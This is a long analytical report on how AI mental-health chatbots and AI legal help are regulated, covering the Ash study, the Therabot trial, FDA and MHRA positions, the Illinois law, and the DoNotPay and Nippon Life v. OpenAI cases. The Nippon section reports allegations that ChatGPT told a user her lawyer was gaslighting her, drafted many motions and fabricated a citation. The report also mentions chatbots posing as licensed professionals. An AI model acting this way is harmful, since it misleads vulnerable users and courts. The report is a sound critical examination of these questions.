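Depression and anxiety fell enough to matter to a patient, although the average depression score ended just above the cut-off for joining the study. Improvement also varied widely between users. Hull and colleagues grouped them by how their symptoms and social lives changed, and 48% fell into a group that barely improved.

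The study had no control group, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from Ash. People tend to answer an advertisement for mental health support when they feel worse than usual, and many would feel better ten weeks later whatever they did. The entry rule strengthens this effect by admitting only people with high scores on the day they join. In addition, 36% of the users were taking psychiatric medication and 24% were seeing a therapist.

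Hull and colleagues acknowledge the problem and try to address it with figures from other research. For example, they compare an improvement in depression of 0.93 with Ash to a placebo effect of 0.28 for digital treatments. Both are effect sizes, which divide a difference in scores by how widely scores vary between people. But the people in the other studies did not answer the same advertisement or pass the same entry rules. The comparison with psychotherapy, which Hull and colleagues put at 0.61 for depression, is weaker still. That figure measures how much better treated patients did than untreated ones, which cancels out natural recovery, whereas the Ash figure compares users with themselves ten weeks earlier and so includes natural recovery as well as any effect of Ash.

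Dropouts are another difficulty. The study required a follow-up assessment, so its results exclude anyone who disliked Ash and deleted it after a day. *Reflections on Slingshot's Real World Study*, from The Hemingway Report, points out that 47% of the people included missed at least one assessment, and that the researchers filled the gaps with statistical estimates. By weeks seven to ten, only 43% of users were still holding sessions, though some had stopped after getting better.

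The safety results are more informative than the symptom scores, but the study's title goes too far in calling the technology safe. The team sent the underlying model ten test messages 100 times each, on subjects such as delusions and suicidal thoughts. The model passed 87.7% of the time, and the safety filters caught all the failures. In real use, the software flagged 76 of 7,493 sessions as a possible crisis. Reviewers checked 1,200 random sessions and found no missed crises, but the true miss rate could still be as high as about 0.25%, or roughly 18 sessions across the whole study. The study also excluded anyone with active suicidal thoughts, a psychotic disorder or severe addiction, the people for whom a chatbot's mistakes would be most dangerous.

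Slingshot has a direct interest in the findings. Hull and Zhang work there, and Slingshot supported the research, according to the company's slides. The slides also list, among the study's findings, "one new relationship" that users could rely on. In the paper, the average number of people users could rely on rose by only about a third of a person, so the slide's figure presumably comes from another calculation.

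### Therabot's randomised trial

A company that wanted to claim its chatbot treats depression would face comparison with Therabot, which researchers at Dartmouth College built. Therabot was the first generative AI chatbot for mental health to show clinical results in a published trial, according to VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026). In that trial, published in 2025, Heinz and colleagues gave Therabot to some adults with significant depression or anxiety, or a raised risk of an eating disorder, and put others on a waiting list. Symptoms fell further among users than among those waiting, Xi reports in *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms* (2026). The difference was still meaningful after eight weeks, and users rated Therabot as similar to a therapist, according to Information for Practice's *Regulators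 struggle to keep up with the fast-moving and complicated landscape*.

Random assignment makes the trial far stronger evidence than the Ash study. The comparison with a waiting list is still weak, because people on the list know they are getting nothing, while users may improve partly because they expect to. A human also monitored every exchange and stepped in when a reply was harmful or departed from the evidence. The trial therefore tested a supervised chatbot, and a company selling the chatbot alone could not assume the same result.

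Nicholas Jacobson, who leads the Dartmouth team, told the FDA's committee that its early models, trained on online support forums and on psychotherapy transcripts, gave unsafe or ineffective answers. The team then had experts write the training conversations by hand. Slingshot relied heavily on transcripts to train Ash, but it added clinicians' annotations and safety filters, and the technology has improved since Dartmouth's first attempts. Nobody has published a direct comparison of the two products, so it is unclear which approach works better.

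One chatbot's success does not mean that another will work. *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression* (Shroff, 2026) reports on a chatbot that did not help women during pregnancy and after birth.

### What the FDA's advisers wanted

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee met on November 6, 2025 to discuss generative AI devices for mental health. Its chair, Ami Bhatt, excluded general-purpose tools from the discussion at the start. The main example was a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with major depression, according to Orrick's *FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee Considers Generative AI Therapy Chatbots for Depression* (2025). The FDA then asked how the advice would change if the company removed the prescription requirement, or if the patients were young.

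| Imaginary product | How members saw the risk | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Prescription therapy for adults with major depression who are not in therapy | Substantial, but it could widen access and shorten waits | A tougher comparison than a waiting list, few excluded patients, measures of daily functioning, the rate of missed safety events, and clinician oversight at first |
| The same therapy over the counter, for people with a diagnosis | Significantly higher; conceivable only for mild cases | Results as strong as under supervision, proof of the diagnosis, long-term safety data |
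| An over-the-counter app that diagnoses and treats depression alone | Higher again, because current AI cannot reliably make the diagnosis | Close agreement with clinicians, extensive randomised trials, a way to stop or hand over to a person |
| An app that does this for several conditions | The highest | A very high standard of evidence and years of further research |
| Prescription therapy for people aged 21 or under | Substantially greater than for adults | Large controlled trials in young people, strict limits on use, continuous clinician oversight |

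Members were strongly uncomfortable with any over-the-counter or autonomous product for the young.

Neither published study would satisfy the committee's list for even the first row. The Therabot trial compared the chatbot with a waiting list, a comparison members considered too weak. The Ash study had no comparison group and excluded the patients at greatest risk, but it did measure loneliness and social contact as well as symptoms, as members wanted. It fits the early stage described by Patricia Arean, one of its four authors, who told the committee that developers should show a chatbot can safely affect its target before running larger trials of whether it works.

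Larger trials are feasible. ReachMD describes one that randomly assigned 995 distressed university students to a conversational AI, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list for 12 weeks, and assessed them again three months later. The group therapy arm is the tougher comparison the committee had in mind.

Some speakers thought even good trials would not be enough. Diana Zuckerman, president of a health research centre, argued that constantly changing products are almost impossible to evaluate, especially for an understaffed agency. Michael Abrams, of the consumer group Public Citizen, warned that authorisation might make it harder for injured patients to seek redress, because companies could cite the FDA's decision in their defence.

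### What the FDA has authorised since

When the committee met, the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI, none of them a generative product for mental health. The agency updated its public list on September 4, 2026, according to FDA's *CDRH New*. *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?* (Moen, 2026), a tracker on an app company's website last checked on September 29, reports that the updated list held 1,614 authorisations and still no such product. Counting such products requires some interpretation of the entries. In July 2025 the FDA said only that a future version of the list might identify devices that use language models.

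The FDA has also produced little of the guidance that Darcy found missing. In a discussion paper published on August 18, 2026, the agency asked how it should assess the risks of generative AI devices and test them before and after sale. Moen reports that guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental health treatments is on the FDA's agenda, but without a date. A pilot scheme called TEMPO covers depression and anxiety, but only devices that patients use alongside a clinician's care.

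The FDA can clear a product built on a language model, as it did with UpDoc's diabetes app in December 2025. Showing that a diabetes app works is easier in one respect, because a blood test can show whether the patient's glucose is under control. Rebecca Haigler, a health policy consultant, told the committee that mental health has no equally clear biological measure, so a therapy chatbot's maker has to rely largely on what patients report.

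Mental health apps can get FDA clearance without using generative AI. In July 2026 the FDA cleared Motivista, a prescription app from Click Therapeutics for the "negative" symptoms of schizophrenia, such as loss of motivation. Kuntz (2026) reports in *FDA Grants Clearance to Motivista, the First Authorized Treatment for Negative Symptoms* that the company supported its application with a phase 3 trial, the large, late-stage kind that drug makers also run. The clearance covers adults already under a clinician's care. Moen counts four psychiatric apps cleared since 2024, and none holds open-ended conversations. By contrast, anyone can download Ash and use it without a clinician, and the user chooses the subject.

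### Function or label

In December 2025 the research institute Data & Society urged the FDA to look past what companies call their chatbots. Its *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (Singh, Vecchione and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models regularly serve as mental health tools whatever their label, and that many developers deliberately choose words like "wellness" or "companionship" to avoid device rules. A chatbot that imitates a session with a clinician or delivers structured therapy carries risks that the wellness label no longer reflects.

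Ash fits this description well. Its model was trained on therapy transcripts, and Slingshot studied Ash in people with at least moderate symptoms of depression or anxiety. Hull and colleagues call it a chatbot "designed for the management of depression and anxiety". Users seem to experience it as something like therapy. They rated their working relationship with Ash about as highly as patients rate theirs with human therapists, and 75% recalled Ash in moments of distress.

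However, function is harder to turn into a rule. A CBT workbook delivers structured therapy, and nobody reviews it before sale. ChatGPT will also act like a therapist if a user asks, so a rule based on function alone would cover a large share of all chatbots. A rule that covered only specialised chatbots could push Ash's users to general ones that may have weaker safeguards. Slingshot's Chicago example is self-serving, but it illustrates that danger.

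Slingshot takes the opposite view. Hull told the committee that existing policy addresses the main risks of low-risk wellness tools, and that Ash repeatedly tells users it cannot diagnose them. An article in the magazine *Reason* likewise argues that apps that do not claim to provide treatment are not devices. The statute's focus on intended use supports this argument and gives companies a rule they can follow before they spend money, which Darcy said Woebot lacked.

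But the FDA can look past a company's denials, as it did with WHOOP, and Slingshot's own launch announcement called Ash "the first AI designed for therapy". The wellness policy also requires a low risk, which a disclaimer cannot establish because it cannot keep vulnerable people away from the app. Joe Braidwood shut down Yara AI, a rival wellness chatbot he co-founded, because he concluded that AI becomes "dangerous" when someone in crisis reaches out, according to Behavioral Health Business' *AI Mental Health App Shuts Down, Citing Safety Concerns and Blurred Line* (2025). Zuckerman told the committee that vulnerable users can move quickly from mild problems to a crisis.

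Although Data & Society describes the risk better, Slingshot's rule is more workable. The FDA could narrow the gap between the two by giving more weight to who uses a product. The company knows from its own questionnaires whether many users have moderate or severe depression, and if they do, the case for calling the product low-risk is weak.

Slingshot's questionnaires are public because it published a study. If the FDA treated published research as proof that a wellness app is really a treatment, companies would have a good reason to stop measuring their apps' effects. Spring Health is exposed in the same way, because it published a pilot study of how what it calls a wellness chatbot affects depression and anxiety (Graupensperger, 2026, *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*). A regulator that wants this evidence might promise not to use a study against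 the company for a fixed period, provided the company publishes all the results.

### Evidence that could support a clinical claim

The Ash study would help anyone planning a proper trial decide how many people to recruit, because it shows how many users are likely to drop out, how many may not benefit and how often a crisis is likely to arise. It cannot support a claim that Ash treats depression. Other researchers can request the numerical data under an agreement, but they cannot judge for themselves how Ash handled the 76 flagged sessions because Slingshot has not released the conversations. Two speakers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked the FDA to require companies to give independent researchers access to their models for testing, but the wellness policy does not require this.

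Hull and colleagues themselves call for randomised trials. Slingshot could recruit for one more easily than Woebot could have in 2017, since its advertisements brought in 1,808 user records in four months. It could randomly assign new users to Ash or an established self-help programme, and include people with more severe symptoms under a clinician's supervision. The company can afford such a trial, but it can already offer Ash to the public without one, and a disappointing result would hurt its business.

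## What happened when Ash left Britain and Illinois restricted AI therapy

Slingshot AI stopped offering Ash in two places within about six months of launching it. The company blocked users in Illinois after the state restricted AI therapy in August 2025, and it withdrew the app from Britain in January 2026. It could keep operating elsewhere, but users in Illinois and Britain lost access while still having the problems that had led them to use the app.

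### How Britain separates devices from wellbeing products

Britain's device regulator, the MHRA, published guidance for makers of mental health software in 2025. IHEEM, a professional body for healthcare engineers, quotes the agency as saying that a product must meet medical device rules if it relies on complex software to diagnose, prevent or treat a condition. The rules therefore depend on both what the product is for and how it works. A large language model is clearly complex, so whether the rules apply to a chatbot like Ash depends on its purpose. According to Health Business' *MHRA launches new guidance on digital mental health technologies*, the guidance explains how makers should define and communicate that purpose.

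On January 27, 2026, the MHRA explained the distinction to the public in simpler terms. A product that claims to diagnose, treat or manage a mental health condition, for example, is a medical device. It must carry a safety mark, and the public can look it up in the agency's online register. Others count as wellbeing or lifestyle products. The MHRA says these may not have been through the same checks, though they are not necessarily unsafe.

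The MHRA had already indicated that some chatbots count as medical devices. In its November 2025 newsletter, *Regulating and Evaluating Digital Mental Health Technologies (DMHTs)*, it reported adding AI therapy chatbots to the examples in its guidance on reporting incidents with medical software. But it has not said exactly where supportive conversation becomes treatment, and the law firm CMS calls the distinction "currently unclear". The counsellors' association NCPS told the MHRA that many tools are presented as wellbeing support but users experience them as therapy. The association wants the rules to take account of how people use a product as well as its stated purpose.

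### Why Slingshot withdrew Ash

The fullest account of the withdrawal comes from the company's side, in a case study presented in 2026 by Megan Coder, a vice president of the Society for Digital Mental Health. Slingshot brought Ash to Britain in July 2025 and spent months talking to regulators before winding the service down. Its chief executive told users, "There isn't a clear regulatory pathway for wellbeing products like ours". In her slides, Coder blamed regulatory ambiguity, "not a safety failure".

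The news site STAT described the problem a little differently. In the January 22 newsletter *FDA clears AI to detect 14 conditions from CT*, Aguilar (2026) reported that Slingshot was worried about breaking the rules, and that Britain leaves little room for companies to claim that a product is not a medical device because they intend it for wellness. On that view, the rules were fairly clear and Ash probably broke them.

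The MHRA's own account is missing, and its public advice, published five days after Aguilar's newsletter, doesn't mention Ash. Neither Coder nor Aguilar describes an order to stop or a formal finding that Ash was a medical device, so Slingshot may have left because of what regulators told it in private or because its lawyers expected trouble.

Slingshot's complaint is partly fair, since the MHRA was still working out how to evaluate such products ten months later. But a route existed for a company willing to call its chatbot a medical device and meet the standards. Slingshot wanted a route for Ash as a wellbeing product, which is harder to justify for an app it had launched as "designed for therapy" and studied in people with symptoms of depression. Device rules can also apply to a product that hasn't been shown to hurt anyone, so the absence of a safety failure doesn't settle much.

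Another American health AI company, OpenEvidence, also withdrew its app from Britain and the EU, according to Telecare Aware's *OpenEvidence app access terminated in the UK and EU*. The app helps doctors find medical evidence. OpenEvidence too cited regulatory uncertainty, and it invited would-be users to make their voices heard. A company that asks for public support as it withdraws is also lobbying, so its stated reasons need some corroboration.

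### Where the British users went

The only study of what Ash's British users did next is a preprint, *Generic AI or Nothing*, which reports a survey of 393 UK adults who had used a purpose-built AI wellbeing app in the 90 days before its withdrawal in January 2026. Coder presents the preprint's main figures as the outcome of Ash's departure and credits them to Slingshot AI. The evidence therefore appears to come from the company with the most to gain from showing that the withdrawal did harm.

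| After the withdrawal | Share of the 393 | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Relied mainly on general-purpose AI | 27% | 106 |
| Had no support at all | 26% | 102 |
| Moved to professional care | 13% | 51 |
| Said their access to support was worse | 60% | 236 |

About a third of respondents do not appear in the first three rows and presumably relied mainly on something else. The 27% also leaves out people who used a general chatbot alongside another source of help. In all, 157 respondents (40%) reported using general-purpose AI for mental health support, mainly because of its instant availability (78%) and cost (74%). Among people who had sought no support since the withdrawal, 81% said their access had got worse. In written answers, which 272 people gave, respondents commonly described distress at losing the service and said general chatbots were worse for mental health.

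According to the preprint, most users turned to general-purpose AI or stopped seeking support, but those two groups add up to only 53%. Even in a random sample of this size, the margin of error would be about five percentage points. The former users who answered the survey are also unlikely to be typical, because people who missed Ash had more reason to reply than people who had forgotten about it. If Slingshot recruited them from its own list of users, which would have been the easiest way to find them, they may also have hoped that their answers would help bring the app back.

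A bigger problem is that the survey had no comparison group. Slingshot could have asked the same questions of American users, who still had Ash. If 20% of them had also relied mainly on a general chatbot during those months, the withdrawal would explain only about seven points of the 27%.

Some of the British users had probably been talking to ChatGPT all along. Mental Health UK's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support* describes a poll in which 37% of UK adults, including 64% of those aged 25 to 34, said they had used an AI chatbot for their mental health or wellbeing. The 40% in the survey is only slightly higher, but the two questions were different.

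The "no support" group is also hard to interpret. The British survey included anyone who had opened the app in the previous three months, so some of the 102 people without support may have stopped using Ash before it closed. In the American study of Ash, more than half of the users had stopped holding sessions by the study's final weeks, some because they felt better.

A single survey after the event also can't show whether anybody's health got worse. The written answers suggest that some people were upset, but strong distress may be fairly uncommon. Verasight's *Most who use AI for mental health wouldn't be very upset* (2025) asked 353 American adults how they would feel if the AI they used for mental health shut down permanently. About 16% said they would be very upset or devastated, and 25% said they would not be upset at all. However, they were only imagining the loss that the British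 users had experienced.

The survey is more convincing on the narrower point that few respondents replaced Ash with professional care. Only 13% did, and some of them might have done so anyway, so a comparison group could only lower the share who moved because of the withdrawal.

### What the Illinois law forbids

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which took effect on August 1, 2025, regulates who may provide therapy, while Britain regulates what a company must prove about a product. Under the Act, no person or company may provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public in Illinois, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it.

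Licensed therapists may still use AI, within limits.

| A therapist may use AI to | A therapist may not let AI |
|---|---|
| schedule appointments and process bills | make therapeutic decisions independently |
| draft general messages that contain no therapeutic advice | communicate therapeutically with clients |
| prepare and maintain records, including therapy notes | produce treatment plans without the therapist's review and approval |
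| analyse anonymised data on clients' progress, subject to review | detect emotions or mental states |

The therapist remains fully responsible for everything the software does. If the therapist records a session and uses AI for supplementary tasks such as notes, the therapist must first tell the client in writing what the AI is for and get the client's explicit consent. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent.

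After a hearing, the state can fine a violator up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the harm and the circumstances. The Act doesn't specify whether a company commits one violation per product, per user or per conversation. If each user counted as a violation, the maker of a chatbot with 1,000 users in Illinois could be fined up to $10 million.

Even a chatbot that beat human therapists in a large randomised trial could not offer therapy in Illinois, because it can't hold a licence. Supervision by a therapist wouldn't change this, because the law bars therapists from letting AI communicate therapeutically with clients. That seems to rule out the arrangement in the Therabot trial, where a human monitored every exchange. The ban on using AI to detect mental states would probably also cover software like Kintsugi's, which looked for signs of depression in speech.

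One official aim of the Illinois law was to protect patients from unqualified AI products. Another was "protecting the jobs" of the state's mental health providers, according to a description quoted in National Law Review's *Illinois Bans AI Therapy, Preserves Human Oversight in Care* (2025). The second aim helps explain why the law makes no exception for a chatbot that works well.

### Wellness apps and general chatbots under the Act

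The Act doesn't mention wellness apps or general-purpose chatbots, so whether it covers them depends on its definition of therapy and one of its exemptions. It defines therapy as services provided "to diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental health, and "improve" is broad enough that it could cover a meditation course. However, the Act exempts self-help materials and educational resources that are open to the public and "do not purport to offer therapy". A recorded course easily fits that exemption, but a chatbot that responds to a user's distress fits it less well because it behaves more like a counsellor than a book.

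Frederic Reamer, a retired professor of social work, has served as an expert witness in cases about AI. Reamer told ClearHealthCosts (2026), a health news site, that Illinois and Nevada would judge Ash by whether its actual behaviour meets their definition of therapy, whatever the company calls it. Reamer is not a lawyer, but the Act supports this reading. It separately forbids providing therapy and advertising it, so a company could break the law without ever using the word "therapy".

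The law is hard to apply to ChatGPT, because someone who describes a panic attack to it may get much the same conversation as an Ash user. OpenAI could argue that it sells a general tool and that the user chose the subject. If Illinois accepts that argument, the law restricts the specialised product but not the general one. If Illinois rejects it, the provider of almost any chatbot available in the state could be fined. The legislature seems unlikely to have wanted either result.

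### How companies responded

By October 2025, without waiting for a court to settle the question, Slingshot was blocking people in Illinois from using Ash and urging them to email their legislators (Fortune, 2025).

The law also affected a company's prospects beyond the state. Joe Braidwood closed Yara AI mainly over safety. According to Behavioral Health Business, the company had found that language models struggle to track how a person changes over time, so its chatbot could not easily tell when a user needed more help than it could offer. But Braidwood also told Fortune (2025) that the Illinois law made the issue "no longer academic" and created a "headwind" for fundraising. One state's ban can discourage start-ups elsewhere because investors have to consider whether other states will copy it.

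It is hard to say whether this was a good result. If Braidwood was right about the danger, the law helped remove an unsafe product, but it would have discouraged investment in a safe one just as much.

### Nevada, Utah and Pennsylvania

Nevada also bans the use of AI to treat mental health. According to Reamer, both the Nevada and Illinois laws allow AI to help with documentation and administration but not to provide psychotherapy or counselling.

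Fortune reports that Utah allows therapy chatbots but requires them to protect users' health information and clearly disclose that they are not human. The privacy duty may matter more than the disclosure. Reamer believes that HIPAA, the main federal medical privacy law, does not cover many AI platforms because it applies only to certain organisations, such as health plans and most healthcare providers. Reamer also warns that a court can order a platform to hand over a user's conversations and identify the user.

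Disclosure addresses deception, but many users rely on Ash despite its existing disclosure that it is not a therapist. Utah's approach keeps the service available but does not establish whether it works. Other states have also chosen to require disclosure, according to Reamer.

In 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character.AI, a more general product whose chatbots play characters, alleging that one had unlawfully presented itself as a licensed medical professional. A state can bring such a case without deciding whether every supportive conversation is therapy. But it can do so only when a chatbot claims a qualification, and a company can train its model not to claim one.

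### The argument about less safe tools

Slingshot says regulators have closed the wrong product. Its head of research, Caitlin Stamatis, describes the choice facing many consumers as "ChatGPT – or nothing", and Derrick Hull, who led its American study, says regulators are applying pressure in the wrong places. Their complaint is an example of the boundary problem that Goodhart described in finance.

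When a specialised app closes, its users may turn to general chatbots, and there are good reasons to worry about that. Samaritans' *AI Chatbots Policy Briefing* warns that a chatbot's safeguards can weaken during a long conversation, and that it may fail to notice when a user is hiding suicidal thoughts. Coder lists four lawsuits over the deaths of young people who had used ChatGPT or Character.AI. The companies settled one of them in January 2026. These are allegations about particular cases, so they can't show how often general chatbots cause harm or whether a specialised app would have done better.

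Slingshot's argument depends on that comparison. Coder's slides list clinical expertise, crisis procedures and supporting evidence as features that specialised tools have and general ones lack. A note on the same slide adds that a product must meet those requirements to be called specialised. Ash has safety filters and a published study, but nobody has published a direct comparison with ChatGPT. Without one, the argument would excuse almost any product, since a company can usually point to something worse that its customers might use.

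It also assumes that Ash's users had no better option. But in a study published in May 2026 by King's Health Partners and others, 10% of the British public said they had used AI for therapy or wellbeing support instead of seeing a trained professional. Some may have faced a long wait or a high price, but closing a chatbot could lead at least a few of them to better care.

The main reply to Slingshot is that regulators should cover general AI tools too. The World Health Organization (WHO) brought together more than 30 experts in January 2026 and raised concerns about young people using tools "neither designed nor tested for mental health", according to HTN's *WHO issues three recommendations for responsible AI use in mental health* (2026). EMJ's *Experts Urge Global Recognition of AI as Public Mental Health Concern* (2026) reports that the WHO wants governments, health systems and companies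 to address general AI products as well as those aimed at mental health. The WHO also recommends that assessments of generative AI's impact include its effects on mental health.

Researchers at Stanford have proposed more specific duties. Chatbots should direct users in crisis to suitable help and never pose as professionals. Independent evaluators should test chatbots that people use for mental health, and developers should give outside auditors access to their models. The researchers would also put therapeutic products in a separate category from general models. ChatGPT would then have to handle a crisis safely but would not need to prove that it treats depression, while a company that sells therapy would have to meet a higher standard.

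This is a better answer than exempting Ash, but it does not help people who lose a service in the meantime. Illinois could restrict specialised apps at once, whereas legislators need time to agree on duties for general chatbots and companies need time to meet them. Meanwhile, a regulator might reasonably let a specialised app stay on sale for a limited period if its maker shows outside testers that it handles crises better than general chatbots do. If the maker can't show that, the risk of users switching to general chatbots is a poor reason to keep the app.

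Britain has started looking for a middle course. On November 23, 2026, the MHRA and NICE, which assesses treatments for the health service, opened applications for a regulatory sandbox, a supervised scheme in which regulators and companies work on products that existing rules fit badly. MHRA's *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026) says the scheme will explore what evidence mental health AI needs and how to evaluate it. The announcement doesn't include permission for participants to sell products that don't meet device rules, so joining would not by itself allow Ash to return. The scheme is also aimed at companies that build mental health technology, so the makers of the general chatbots that many of Ash's former users now rely on have little reason to apply.

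## DoNotPay, ChatGPT and legal help without a licence

Illinois passed a law in 2025 to restrict AI therapy. It already had two old laws on legal services, and a federal court in Chicago has to decide whether one of them applies to ChatGPT. An earlier dispute concerned DoNotPay, a subscription service that advertised itself as a robot lawyer. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, acted against its advertising, and private plaintiffs accused it of practising law without a licence.

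### From legal information to legal advice

In the United States, anyone may give legal information, which is the same for everyone who asks. A library can lend a guide to eviction law, and a court's website can explain how to file a form. States reserve legal advice for lawyers. Marz's working definition of legal advice is applying the law to one person's facts and recommending what to do.

Suppose a tenant facing eviction asks a chatbot how long tenants in their state have to respond to an eviction lawsuit. The chatbot states the deadline and explains what happens to tenants who miss it. This is information, because any tenant in the state could get the same answer. An explanation of the boxes on the court's response form is also information.

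The tenant then mentions that the landlord accepted part of the rent a week after sending the eviction notice, and asks whether that matters. To answer, the chatbot has to apply a rule to one person's facts. If it replies that taking the money may have cancelled the notice, and that the tenant should say so in a response filed by Friday, it has also recommended a course of action. A lawyer who told a client the same thing would be giving legal advice. If the tenant asks the chatbot to write the response, it also prepares a court document. The Illinois Supreme Court's definition of law practice, which Nippon Life (2026) quotes in its complaint against OpenAI, covers both advising clients and preparing court papers.

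The tenant probably won't notice the change, because the product, its label and its disclaimers stay the same. Unlike a printed guide, ChatGPT also takes earlier messages into account, so once the tenant has described the landlord's behaviour, even a general question may get a personal answer.

A company could design its chatbot to give only general information. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* argues that a chatbot's design, rather than its accuracy or disclaimers, determines whether it is providing information or engaging in unauthorised practice. But a chatbot limited to general information would not tell the tenant whether the rule helps them, which is what they most need to know.

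### What DoNotPay promised

DoNotPay launched in 2015 and helped customers with tasks such as disputing fees and cancelling subscriptions. It later claimed to fight companies and the government across "two hundred areas of the law", according to the FTC's complaint. It also promoted features for divorce settlements, restraining orders and living trusts, where mistakes can do far more harm than in a fee dispute.

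The FTC announced its case in September 2024. The table sets the company's advertising beside the agency's allegations.

| What DoNotPay advertised | What the FTC alleged |
|---|---|
| "The world's first robot lawyer", able to draft demand letters, contracts and small-claims complaints | The company never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer, and hired no lawyers to check its quality |
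| Praise from the *Los Angeles Times* | The quotation came from a high-school student's opinion piece on a blog that the newspaper hosts |
| A check of a small business's website for legal violations, using only the customer's email address | The claim was false or misleading |
| A general membership that included certain features | Some of those features were not available to general members |

DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying any of this. The FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued in January 2025, contains only two findings, which identify the company and confirm that the agency has jurisdiction. The lack of testing therefore remains an allegation, although the order lets the FTC treat its allegations as true if it has to sue for the money.

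DoNotPay had to pay $193,000 and email everyone who subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the settlement. For 20 years it may not claim that its service performs like a lawyer unless it already has reliable evidence. The order defines such evidence as tests or other research that qualified people have conducted objectively, using methods the profession accepts.

The same condition applies to claims about other professional work, including medical, psychological and veterinary services. If DoNotPay launched a "robot vet", it would need evidence before advertising that the product performed like a real vet. But the company would not have to show anyone that evidence before selling the product, whereas premarket review would require it to.

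Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to also require clear disclaimers about inaccurate advice and audits before and after each product's release. The FTC (2025) declined because it considered the ban on unsupported claims sufficient. DoNotPay can therefore go on selling untested documents if it makes no unsupported claims about how well they work. According to Techdirt, it now calls itself an "AI consumer champion".

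The order requires DoNotPay to keep customers' complaints and refund requests, along with any test results that cast doubt on its advertising, and the FTC can ask to see them. The company doesn't have to publish these records, so customers and state bars can't use them to judge the next legal chatbot unless the FTC releases them.

### Deception and the missing licence

The FTC charged DoNotPay over what it told customers, not over its lack of a law licence. The State Bar of California had claimed that DoNotPay was practising law without authorisation. In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2024) wrote that his vote should not count as support for that claim, because the FTC does not enforce state licensing laws. He also doubted that the public would benefit from aggressive enforcement of lawyers' monopoly against a system that gave accurate advice, or against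 a company that honestly advertised a lesser service.

A customer and a competing law firm both sued DoNotPay for practising law without a licence. The customer, Faridian, filed a proposed class action in California in March 2023. He had bought demand letters, a small-claims filing, company agreements and a job discrimination complaint, and alleged that some were unusable. The complaint in *Faridian v. DoNotPay* described the product as, at best, a fill-in-the-blanks exercise and accused the company of breaking the state's licensing law. DoNotPay settled for an undisclosed sum, according to Hickey in *Access to Justice, AI, and the Unauthorized Practice of Law*. The law firm, MillerKing of Illinois, brought a similar claim, but a federal court dismissed it for lack of standing because the firm had not shown that it had been injured itself. Neither case produced a ruling on whether DoNotPay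 had practised law.

The FTC's approach works in all 50 states without anyone having to define the practice of law, but it mainly catches companies that exaggerate what their products can do. A deception case against OpenAI would be much harder to bring, because the company never needed to call ChatGPT a robot lawyer to attract people with legal problems, and it tells users in its terms not to treat the answers as a substitute for professional advice.

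### Nippon Life's case against OpenAI

On March 4, 2026, Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI over a dispute it thought it had settled. According to the complaint, Graciela Dela Torre had disability insurance through her employer, and Nippon stopped her payments in 2021. She sued, and in January 2024 she settled, giving up all claims in return for a payment. The court dismissed the case "with prejudice", which means she could not bring it again.

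A year later Dela Torre wrote to her lawyer that she wanted to challenge the settlement. He replied that she had signed a release and the case could not be reopened. Nippon alleges that she uploaded this reply to ChatGPT and asked whether the lawyer was gaslighting her, and that ChatGPT answered that he was. She then dismissed her lawyers and asked the court to reopen the case, using a motion that Nippon says ChatGPT drafted.

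On February 13, 2025, the court refused to reopen the lawsuit. It found that Dela Torre had simply had second thoughts, which were not a valid reason to reopen it, and that the settlement was valid and enforceable. The judge's findings concern the settlement, not ChatGPT's part in the dispute.

By then Dela Torre had begun a second lawsuit against two other companies, and in March 2025 she added Nippon to it. In its complaint against OpenAI, Nippon attributes nearly 90 filings in the two cases to ChatGPT. It lists 44 motions and similar papers in the second case alone, plus 14 requests for the court to accept facts without proof, although one document seems to appear in both lists. Nippon says responding cost it about $300,000. It wants that sum back, $10 million in punitive damages and an order barring OpenAI from practising law in Illinois.

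Nippon's evidence that Dela Torre used ChatGPT looks solid. In one of her filings, she called it a tool designed for people like her, and some of her papers contain the same scales-of-justice symbol that ChatGPT puts in its answers. One filing cites a court decision, *Carr v. Gateway*, that does not exist under that name and citation. When Nippon asked ChatGPT about the case, it gave the same false citation and year.

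It is less clear that ChatGPT caused the dispute. According to the complaint, Dela Torre told her lawyer on January 3, 2025 that she wanted to reopen the case, and turned to ChatGPT on or about January 7. The chatbot may have strengthened a decision she had already made. Nippon has a better argument about the number of motions, since a person without legal training would struggle to write so many alone. Nippon also points to the injuries Dela Torre says she has to her hands and elbows.

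### OpenAI's answer

In May 2026, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use ChatGPT in doing so, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) describes both sides' further arguments.

| Nippon's claim | Nippon's argument | OpenAI's answer |
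|---|---|---|
| Interference with a contract | Dela Torre told ChatGPT about the settlement, and it drafted the motion that broke it | ChatGPT cannot have the knowledge or intent that this claim requires |
| Helping to abuse the legal process | Dela Torre filed papers to punish Nippon and could not have kept it up without ChatGPT | The same, and the judge in her cases was the person to deal with poor arguments |
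| Unlicensed practice of law | ChatGPT gives legal advice and drafts court papers, and has no licence | ChatGPT is not a person and uses no legal knowledge or skill |

Nippon replied that the defendant is OpenAI, which trained the model, and that OpenAI knew about Dela Torre's conversations because it monitors chats. The complaint describes automated safety systems and human reviewers, but a company that scans conversations for abuse doesn't necessarily know about each user's contracts.

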